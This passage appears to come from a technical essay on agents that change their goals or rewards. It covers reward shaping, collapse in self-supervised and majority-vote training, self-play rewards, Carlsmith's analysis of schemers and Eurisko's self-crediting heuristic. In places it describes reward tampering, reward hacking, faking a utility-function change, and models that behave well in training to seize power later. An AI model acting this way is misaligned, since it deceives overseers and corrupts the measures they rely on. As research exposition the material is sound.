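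Deleting part of a goal is safest when that part can't matter again. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent proves or disproves the conjecture, it can delete the irrelevant half of its goal to save memory. Bostrom mentions that the sea squirt does something similar with an ability instead of a goal. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

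### Changing a goal to be trusted or feared

A commitment usually makes a goal more complicated, but the agent's reasoning is the same. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that expects an attack and adds a term to its utility function that values revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent. The agent then shows the new function to its opponent. If the opponent believes it and stays away, the agent never has to take revenge. An ordinary threat might fail because the opponent knows that revenge would waste resources under the agent's original goal. Promises have the same weakness, since an agent may gain nothing by keeping its word once the other side has cooperated.

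According to Miller and colleagues, it normally makes sense for an agent to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe that function. The agent would do even better by faking the change, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

A series of sensible changes can also end badly. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser judged each change by the goal it had at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that, when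 it first changed its goal, it should have added a refusal to make any later change that was worse by its original goal.

They also argue that competition could make utility functions converge. Suppose many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. An AI can then gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes others treat it well. Its rivals have to do the same to survive, and this continues until the survivors have given up nearly all of their original goals. If one utility function is best for gaining resources, every survivor will have it.

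Miller and colleagues call this convergence "merely a possibility". The best function for an agent may depend on which functions the others have, since an aggressive agent does well among passive ones but badly among other aggressive ones. Convergence could also make it easier for the AIs to cooperate, which would ease the competition that caused it.

### A different reward for a limited agent

Designers face a similar choice when they decide what goal to give an agent. The obvious answer is to reward it for exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that guides an agent from the standard by which somebody else judges it. This leads to the *optimal reward problem*:

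R* = the reward function R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when a particular agent pursues the reward R in its environment, and F is the designer's score for that history. The best R therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. The designer's own score should already be the best reward for an agent with no limits, but a different reward may be better for a bounded agent.

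Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares. Walls divide the grid into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The alternative *internal reward* combined a term for eating with a term for novelty, which rewarded actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square. A search over the weights of these two terms found the pair that led to the most worms eaten.

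In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. Reaching a worm could require looking eight moves ahead, and from some squares a bird with less foresight couldn't find a plan that reached food. The novelty reward made it explore systematically until it could find one. At some planning depths, this helped at least as much as letting the bird plan two moves further ahead. The benefit disappeared at a depth of eight, when the bird no longer needed help, and at a depth of zero, when it acted at random regardless of its reward.

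The second experiment removed the limit on planning but let the bird see a worm only when it was on the same square. These are the average results, converted to worms per 200,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | about 1,200 |
| Limited sight, rewarded only for eating | about 2 |
| Limited sight, best internal reward | about 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | about 23,100 |

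The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to a place where it had once found food. A new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten. The best internal reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. The bird with this reward ate thousands of times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating, although its goal was largely irrelevant by the designer's standard.

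Another experiment connects this to the incentive to simplify one's surroundings. The grid had a dark room in the middle, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and the best internal reward heavily penalised errors in the bird's model of the world. With this reward, the bird learned to take the long way round the room, and ate more than six times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating. On another grid, where a fan blew the bird off course, a bird with the same reward ate 97% as many worms as one with a reward tuned for that grid. Sorg and colleagues describe this as a small, preliminary sign that such rewards can transfer between settings.

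The weights still have to be chosen carefully. Singh and colleagues had earlier tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that needed food and water. Only food counted towards its score, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. With some other reward functions, the agent was thirsty much less often but ate less, because it put so much effort into getting water.

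A realistic agent that understood its own limits could have the same reason to give its later self a different reward. The bird would eat more worms if it cared about novelty, which would be an improvement by its present goal. But these gains depended on a search that counted worms throughout. If the bird replaced its goal completely, it would have no reason to change back when novelty stopped leading to food. It would be safer to keep judging results by the original goal and use the new reward only as guidance.

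### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some guidance can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how promising it is. On every move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

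γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For any bounded Φ, the policies that are best with this addition are exactly those that were best without it.

To prove this, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts that. After H moves, everything has cancelled except

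γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as H grows. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy gets the same addition from a given start, so the ranking of policies can't change. The same argument works for tasks that end if Φ is zero in every final state.

Without this form, a reward for progress can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles, because it collected the reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away from it.

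In a simplified version, a rider starts 10 metres from the goal, moves one metre per step, and earns a reward of 1 for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.99. The rider can go straight to the goal or keep moving one metre forward and one metre back forever.

| Reward | Ride straight to the goal | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for arriving | 0.91 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for each metre closer | 1.87 | 5.03 |
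| The same, plus shaping with Φ = −0.1 × distance | 1.91 | 1.00 |

Never arriving earns the most reward under the simple bonus. With shaping, both totals rise by exactly 1 because Φ at the start is −1, so riding straight still leads by 0.91.

Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of this kind to rewards that lacked the potential form. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, the only other safe change of this type is rescaling the original reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change that preserves the best policies in a particular task.

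Even if shaping doesn't alter the best policy, it can change which policy a bounded agent finds, because such an agent may not find the best one. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) considers a planner that looks only H moves ahead, so the final term, γᴴΦ(s_H), remains in its total. The shaping then works like the estimate a chess program makes of a position when it stops searching.

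For example, suppose a bird is three squares from a worm, looks one move ahead, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It assigns a value of zero both to moving towards the worm and to moving away. Let Φ be the true value of each square, which is 0.9 at two squares from the worm, 0.81 at three and 0.729 at four. A step towards the worm then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step away earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The bird now moves towards the worm, even though it still looks only one move ahead.

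If a planner's only limit is short foresight, a potential like this corrects the problem completely. Many planners also make mistakes in the middle of a plan, for instance because they sample only a few of the possible futures, and shaping is less useful against these errors. It adds the same total to any two plans of the same length that start and end in the same states, while an unrestricted reward can add more to one of them. Sorg and colleagues found that unrestricted rewards could outperform even the best estimates applied at the end of the search, but these rewards lack the guarantee that shaping provides.

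### Rewards written by language models

Finding a good reward takes a lot of searching. Singh and colleagues tried every combination on a grid of values. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjusted the reward while the agent was acting, in whatever direction improved the agent's results by the designer's standard. Both methods could only choose weights for features that people had already thought of.

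Language models can write the whole reward function. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated task and writes several possible reward functions. The system trains a robot controller with each one and scores the results with a fixed measure of task performance. It then gives GPT-4 the scores and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes an improved set. Eureka's rewards led to better results than human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Most of its rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' versions. In a few cases the correlation was negative but Eureka's version still worked better, as the optimal reward problem would suggest for bounded learners.

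Eureka solves that problem by trial and error, so its results depend on the fixed measure. For a simulated humanoid, the measure was running speed. The first reward scored well on it, but speed left out something that people cared about. When people gave feedback on the movement itself, the system found a slower but steadier gait, which most of the people who compared videos preferred.

Work published in 2025 changed where the judgement comes from. REvolve, by Rishi Hazra and colleagues, was designed for tasks such as driving, in which good behaviour is hard to express as a formula. A language model writes and combines reward functions, and people's preferences between the resulting behaviours determine which functions are kept. R*, by Pengyi Li and colleagues, separates the structure of a reward from its numerical weights. A language model revises the structure and writes several critic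 functions that compare pieces of the robot's behaviour. Where the critics agree, the system uses their comparisons to tune the weights. This makes the search more efficient, but the model then supplies part of the standard for the reward it writes. Critics written by the same model may share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

A developer who worries about such mistakes could ask the model to write only a potential Φ, and have fixed code turn it into a shaping reward. Even a badly chosen potential would then leave the best policy unchanged, though it could still mislead a bounded learner. If the model gave squares higher values the further they were from the worm, a bird that looked only one move ahead would walk away from its food.

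## Training in which a system supplies its own measure of success

In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function, but training changes a separate robot controller. Other methods train the same network that measures success. Training can then raise the score by changing how the network measures success, even if the network does no planning.

A simple case comes from image recognition. Labelling photographs takes a lot of work, so researchers often train networks on unlabelled ones. The network turns each image into a *code*, a list of numbers that other programs can later use to recognise objects. To get useful codes, the training program makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both the same code. A cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the code should keep whatever the two copies have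 in common.

Let f(x) be the code for image x, and let x₁ and x₂ be the two copies. The *loss*, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average squared distance between their codes:

L = average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

If the network gives every image the same code c, the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0. A squared distance can't be negative, so no network can get a lower loss, even though these codes don't distinguish a dog from a bridge. Researchers call this *representation collapse*.

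Training can reach the constant code gradually, because the network keeps lowering its loss as it shrinks its codes towards zero. For example, multiplying every code by 0.9 multiplies the loss by 0.81.

### Preventing a constant code

SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, also compares each copy with other images. Its loss for one copy is

−log [exp(s(x₁, x₂)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(x₁, x_k)/τ)]

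where s measures how similar two codes are, τ is a fixed number, and the sum covers the matching copy and all the other images. This works like a multiple-choice test in which the network has to pick out the matching copy. A constant code makes every option look equally similar, so the network can only guess. With 256 options, its loss is log 256, or about 5.5, while a network that clearly separates the matching copy can get close to zero. The disadvantage is that the test needs many options, and SimCLR worked best with thousands of images at a time. It also pushes apart the codes of two different dogs, which may not be helpful.

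VICReg, by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun (2021), does without these comparisons. It keeps the original loss and adds a penalty for each position j in the code:

max(0, 1 − σ_j)

σ_j is the standard deviation of the number in position j across a batch of images. A constant code has no variation, so it gets the full penalty of 1 in every position. The network could avoid this penalty by copying one varying number into every position, so VICReg also penalises correlations between positions.

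With a third method, *stopped gradients*, the constant code is still a perfect solution, but training is unlikely to reach it. In SimSiam (2020), by Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, a small extra network uses the code of one copy to predict the code of the other. Training treats the second code as a fixed target, so it improves the prediction without moving the target closer. When Chen and He let training adjust both sides, the codes collapsed, and a classifier using them scored 0.1% on a test with 1,000 kinds of object, the same as guessing. With the stopped gradient, it scored 67.7%. In 2021, Yuandong Tian and colleagues partly explained this by showing that, in simplified linear networks, training moves away from the constant solution under suitable settings.

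Both approaches were still in use in late 2025. Meta's DINOv3 trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself and adds a term that spreads the codes out. LeJEPA, by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, drops the stopped gradient and relies on a term that pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, so a constant code scores badly.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

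A language model can supply its own measure by voting on its answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the correct answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. The program finds the most common final answer.
3. Each solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
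4. Training on 32 of the solutions makes those that earned the reward more likely.

The method can work very well. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Trained models also exceeded the accuracy that the original model achieved by majority vote. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a test of graduate-level science.

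Majority voting works when correct answers tend to agree with each other more than mistakes do. But the reward measures only agreement. If 60% of a model's solutions to each question share the most common answer, its average reward is 0.6. A model that answers "0" to every question has perfect agreement, so it earns 1, the highest possible reward. The usual algorithms learn from differences between solutions to the same question, so once every solution gives the same answer, the reward can't move the model away from it.

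Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They developed a very similar method at about the same time and ran it on 17,398 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when the correct answers were used as labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the model's reward jumped. By then, the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

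Later results suggest that this is a general problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuned five rewards that a model can derive from its own outputs, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, training with majority voting collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The model found trivial ways to raise the other rewards. One reward was the probability the model assigned to its whole response, which shrinks with each added token, so the responses became very short. Another rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

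The starting model also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting helped only models with specialised training in mathematics. A general model training on science questions improved at first but collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. However, a Llama model that initially failed did benefit after it was trained on written-out reasoning, particularly when it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

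### What the vote does to one question

He and colleagues calculated how the reward affects a model's answers to a single question. Training often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If each round of training found the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose this factor is 2, and the model gives a popular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time. Five rounds multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 32, which raises its probability to about 96% and lowers that of the correct answer to about 2%. Real training shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but by less in each round. He and colleagues proved that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote.

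*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the majority answer can be wrong. It can be wrong by chance in a small sample, or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Drawing more samples makes the first error less likely but the second more certain.

The theorem doesn't explain the collapse to a single answer. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to each question, its accuracy on those questions would equal the original majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. A model that answers "0" to everything has changed the majority answer on most questions, which violates the theorem's assumption. The collapse more likely happens because all the questions share one network, so a change that makes "0" more common on one question can do the same on others.

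### Why wrong votes can still help

All the questions train the same network, which also helps to explain the early gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates from majority votes with those from the correct answers. In one model's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. They estimated that the update based on votes would still raise the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of these. At ordinary batch sizes, each question contributed less than 1% of the change in its own answers, so the other questions outweighed its wrong label.

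This works only if the mistakes don't all push in the same direction. Equal pushes from 256 questions add up to 256 times one push if they share a direction, but only about 16 times one push if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately making 20% of the rewards wrong. When they chose the errors at random, the average update kept its direction. When they instead penalised long correct solutions and rewarded short incorrect ones, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 31% errors of this kind, the average update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

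A habit of answering "0" can cause errors on every question, and those errors won't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues' main training runs lasted only 20 steps, ending well before longer runs collapsed. Even so, the model's majority-vote accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers. Over nine of those steps, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

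### Keeping self-agreement useful

One remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues showed that correct answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point. They also took labels from a frozen copy of the original model, which stabilised training with similar accuracy. Giving the same answer to every problem then earns a reward only where the original model voted for that answer, so it no longer earns a perfect score. Wilson and colleagues had less encouraging results with frozen labels. In their tests, these labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update.

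Training on small sets of questions is also safer. In He and colleagues' 600-step runs, training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer questions and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Training on 32 questions improved results on other tests even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a network can fit a few questions without changing its general behaviour. That would explain why the early results on 30 competition problems looked stable.

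*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of the questions and reports stable voting accuracy, whereas accuracy under ordinary majority voting declines sharply. But a model that answers "0" to both versions would still earn full reward, so this method, like SimSiam, only makes the trivial solution harder to reach.

An independent check removes more of the incentive. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the votes with an external tool and weights them by the results, so a fixed answer loses influence wherever the check shows it is wrong.

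The model can sometimes check its own answers, if checking is much easier than finding an answer. In one experiment by He and colleagues, models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then judge their own attempts. These judgements became less accurate at first, as the models began to produce solutions that exploited mistakes in the checking, but accuracy later recovered. The models' actual performance on the task rose throughout.

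### Systems that set their own tasks

Some systems also write their own questions. A *proposer* creates tasks, and a *solver* attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model does both jobs for coding tasks, and running the code provides the correct results. Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced R-Zero in the same year. It trains two copies of a model, one for each job, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

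The proposer needs a reward too, and the obvious choices fail. These are the rewards that three formulas would give, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

| Successful attempts | Reward s | Reward 1 − s, or 0 if all or none succeed | Reward 1 − 2 × the distance of s from ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
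| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A proposer that earns s does best by setting trivial tasks such as 1 + 1. Both it and the solver then get perfect scores, but the solver learns nothing. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the second formula as a common choice. It gives no reward for trivial or apparently impossible tasks, but it rewards tasks that the solver almost never completes the most. The third formula gives the highest reward for tasks of medium difficulty, where the solver's results vary most and it therefore has the most to learn.

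Rewarding medium difficulty also pushes the proposer to make harder tasks as the solver improves, because old tasks become too easy and bring less reward. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver take turns training, and this pressure leads the proposer to combine subtasks into longer sequences. The proposer gets no reward for tasks that are malformed or that the program can't check.

Without a check on task quality, a bad task can look just like a difficult one. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and it makes the reward conditional on a quality filter. R-Zero's formula is especially vulnerable because it doesn't use correct answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes R-Zero's reward as depending on the probability of the solver's most common answer and peaking when that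 probability is one half. A question about the next toss of a fair coin could therefore earn full reward, even though the solver can't learn to answer it.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the filter matters when a proposer writes short Python programs and a solver predicts their output. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whether the solver's reward came from the true output or from agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy ended below 1% in all four runs.

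The unfiltered runs failed for different reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement converged on shared answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Solvers rewarded for matching the true output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how the computer displayed decimals. Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every program has one definite output. Even without the filter, solvers rewarded for matching true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

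Giving the proposer access to the true outputs didn't protect the second group of solvers, and in the Python experiment it made them collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think this happened because the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, which the solver could more easily reach agreement on.

They conclude that filtering tasks matters more for stability than reward design. But He and colleagues' results suggest that filtering isn't always enough. Their large training set contained ordinary mathematics problems with definite answers, and rewarding agreement still led to collapse. Good tasks keep the proposer from inventing false difficulty, but the solver can still be rewarded for consistently giving the same wrong answer.

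Even well-posed tasks of medium difficulty may not be useful. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding tasks on which several solvers disagree, instead of tasks that make one solver uncertain. *CompassPlay* adjusts the proposer's reward to reflect how a task changes the solver. This reward is closer to what the designer wants, but somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvement.

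### Incentives without a plan

A system can also make its future inputs easier when nobody has asked it to choose them. Krueger and colleagues studied this in 2020, partly with the loophole test described earlier, in which a worse prediction now made a later one easier. In their second test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choice. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. The training algorithm counted only the current round, so the learner should never have cooperated.

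Ordinary training produced learners that refused to cooperate. When Krueger and colleagues added the same outer loop as before, which copied the best learners, cooperation often became common. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the loop to copy.

This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, so that its time horizon was no longer than the inner training's. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so the reward the loop measures includes the benefit of that earlier choice. The same correlation could mislead Q-learning without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although its settings gave future rewards no weight.

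They also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions affected both users' interests and which users came back. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation assumed that recommendations could have these effects, so it shows how selection can strengthen such shifts but not how large they would be on a real news site.

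Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

The predictor in the loophole test consisted of two adjustable numbers, so it couldn't represent its loss or plan to reduce it. Its incentive to use the loophole didn't depend on a plan, and neither does an image network's incentive to learn a constant code.

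### Does a trained system seek its reward?

A more capable network might represent its own reward and pursue it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect this by default. Turner was writing about methods like PPO, which use reward to adjust a network directly. The reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the resulting system need not value reward.

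In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot is doing this, its network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press the button more often. If its present goal is to tidy up, it has no reason to press the button. The realistic chess agent refused to set its utility to a constant for the same reason.

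Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra made the related argument that a model that aims for high ratings can outscore one that aims to do what human raters want, because the raters make systematic mistakes.

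The strength of this reply depends on how often the reward differs from actual success at the task during training. Suppose a scanner scores the parcel sorter and never makes a mistake. Aiming for the right bins and aiming for a high score then earn the same reward, so training does not directly favour either. If the scanner predictably misreads 2% of labels, a sorter that follows the scanner's mistakes can score up to two percentage points higher than one that sorts every parcel correctly. But training can reinforce this only if the sorter sometimes tries it, and a sorter could learn to follow the scanner's mistakes as a set of habits without representing the score.

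Other designs give reward a more direct role. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high predicted totals. Turner's argument doesn't cover such systems, since seeking reward is part of how they choose actions. To tell whether a trained language model seeks reward, we would need evidence about how it generalises, such as what it does the first time the reward clearly conflicts with the intended task. The collapse of majority voting doesn't settle this, because a model can learn to answer "0" without representing the vote.

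### A preference for simple functions

The measure makes these collapses to a constant code or a fixed answer optimal. Both solutions are simple, but simplicity alone doesn't earn reward. If a model is rewarded for correct answers, replying "0" to everything is just as simple and earns very little. A general preference for simple functions may still affect which of several equally good solutions training finds, even when the reward doesn't depend on simplicity.

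Chris Mingard and colleagues have studied where this preference comes from. A simple example is a single artificial neuron with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so if a coin toss decided the output for each, all the outputs would be 0 about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. But the neuron outputs 0 for every combination whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens about once in 128 attempts if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Even before training, the neuron is therefore far more likely to produce all zeros than coin tosses are.

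Larger networks can compute far more functions, but Mingard and colleagues found that they have a similar bias: with random weights, they produced functions with compressible tables much more often than complicated ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) compared ordinary training with choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Because random weights so rarely fit the data, the results for random choice had to be estimated. The functions most likely under random choice were broadly the ones that training found most often. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how networks turn weights into functions rather than from the training algorithm.

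In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered what this might imply about the goals that AI systems learn. He was cautious about one theoretical explanation, the Levin bound, under which a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. The result may be close to trivial, because for any probability distribution we can choose a language that gives the likely outcomes short descriptions. Carlsmith found the experiments more substantial because they measured simplicity by how well a standard method compressed each function.

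He gave another reason why training might favour simplicity. If a network uses fewer parameters for one job, it has more left for others, which could raise its reward. This is an indirect reward for simplicity, whereas the preference that Mingard and colleagues measured exists before training begins.

Some researchers argue from simplicity that training may produce *schemers*, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate this strategy, so training could produce a schemer with an especially simple one. A model that shares its designers' goal must have that particular goal, which may be complicated.

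Carlsmith accepts that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but thinks the advantage may be tiny. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway to understand its situation, so turning one of them into a goal may take little more than a pointer to it. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to give each one a different label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical goal instead of the simplest possible one would take at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total in a model with a trillion parameters.

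This is only a rough illustration, and nobody knows whether networks store goals this way. A preference for simplicity may also be less justified for goals than for beliefs. Simple beliefs can be useful because many patterns in the world are simple, but unless there are objectively correct goals, a goal's simplicity is no similar reason to think it is right.

A very strong preference for simple goals could also have odd results. If maximising the amount of hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal available, training could produce a model with that goal even if every task had been about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks it more natural to expect a goal connected with the training tasks, such as getting gold.

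## What systems that rewrite their own code have done

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat at Stanford University built Eurisko, a program that searched for new ideas using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Eurisko treated its heuristics as ideas too, so one heuristic could rewrite another or write a new one. Each heuristic had a score that rose when it helped produce something valuable, and Eurisko spent more time on heuristics with high scores.

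One new heuristic in Eurisko quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it contributed nothing, but listed itself as one of the creators when other parts of the program produced something valuable. This was reward tampering, since the heuristic changed the record that determined its own score. This required no planning, because Eurisko produced many heuristics and its scoring favoured one that happened to collect credit. Lenat found this sort of tampering hard to prevent, since the heuristics could also rewrite any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it.

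Eurisko also helped Lenat design fleets that won a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. Lenat did much of the work himself, weeding out poor ideas between runs, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

### Why Eurisko's predecessor worked

Lenat built Eurisko because his earlier program AM had stopped producing useful results. AM started in the mid-1970s with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics. It rediscovered the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. Its heuristics never changed, and they became less useful as AM moved from sets to numbers. Lenat hoped that a program that could also improve its heuristics would keep making discoveries.

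In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's early success differently. They argued that the programming language Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a mathematical definition written in it often produce another sensible definition. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. For example, its test for whether two lists are equal compared the first items, then applied the same test to the rest of each list. If AM deleted the comparison of first items, the program would test whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

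The heuristics were also Lisp programs, but they were much longer, and small changes usually broke them. For Eurisko, Lenat therefore split each heuristic into many short parts with separate meanings, so that small changes would again be likely to produce something useful. Amarel's river crossing had shown that a good representation shortens the search for a solution, and AM and Eurisko suggest that it also shortens the search for a better rule.

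This explanation makes AM less impressive, because part of the mathematics was already in the language Lenat chose. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also argued in 1984 that the published accounts of AM did not match its code, so it is hard to tell how much the program found by itself.

### The loop in modern systems

A language model can read code and roughly predict what a change will do, so newer systems depend less on a language in which small random changes make sense. Most of them change a *harness*, the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and often scores its work. The model itself usually stays the same. A typical system repeats four steps:

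1. An agent proposes a change to the harness, often after reading how an earlier version performed.
2. The system runs the changed version on a set of tasks.
3. An evaluation program scores the results.
4. The system keeps the new version if it does well enough, and later changes build on it.

This loop combines foresight with selection. The agent may have a good reason for proposing a change, but the loop selects changes by their score, so it can keep a change that raises the score for a bad reason.

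According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole families of related agents perform.

The Gödel machine is impractical because it must prove that a change is beneficial before making it, which is rarely possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later change might build on it.

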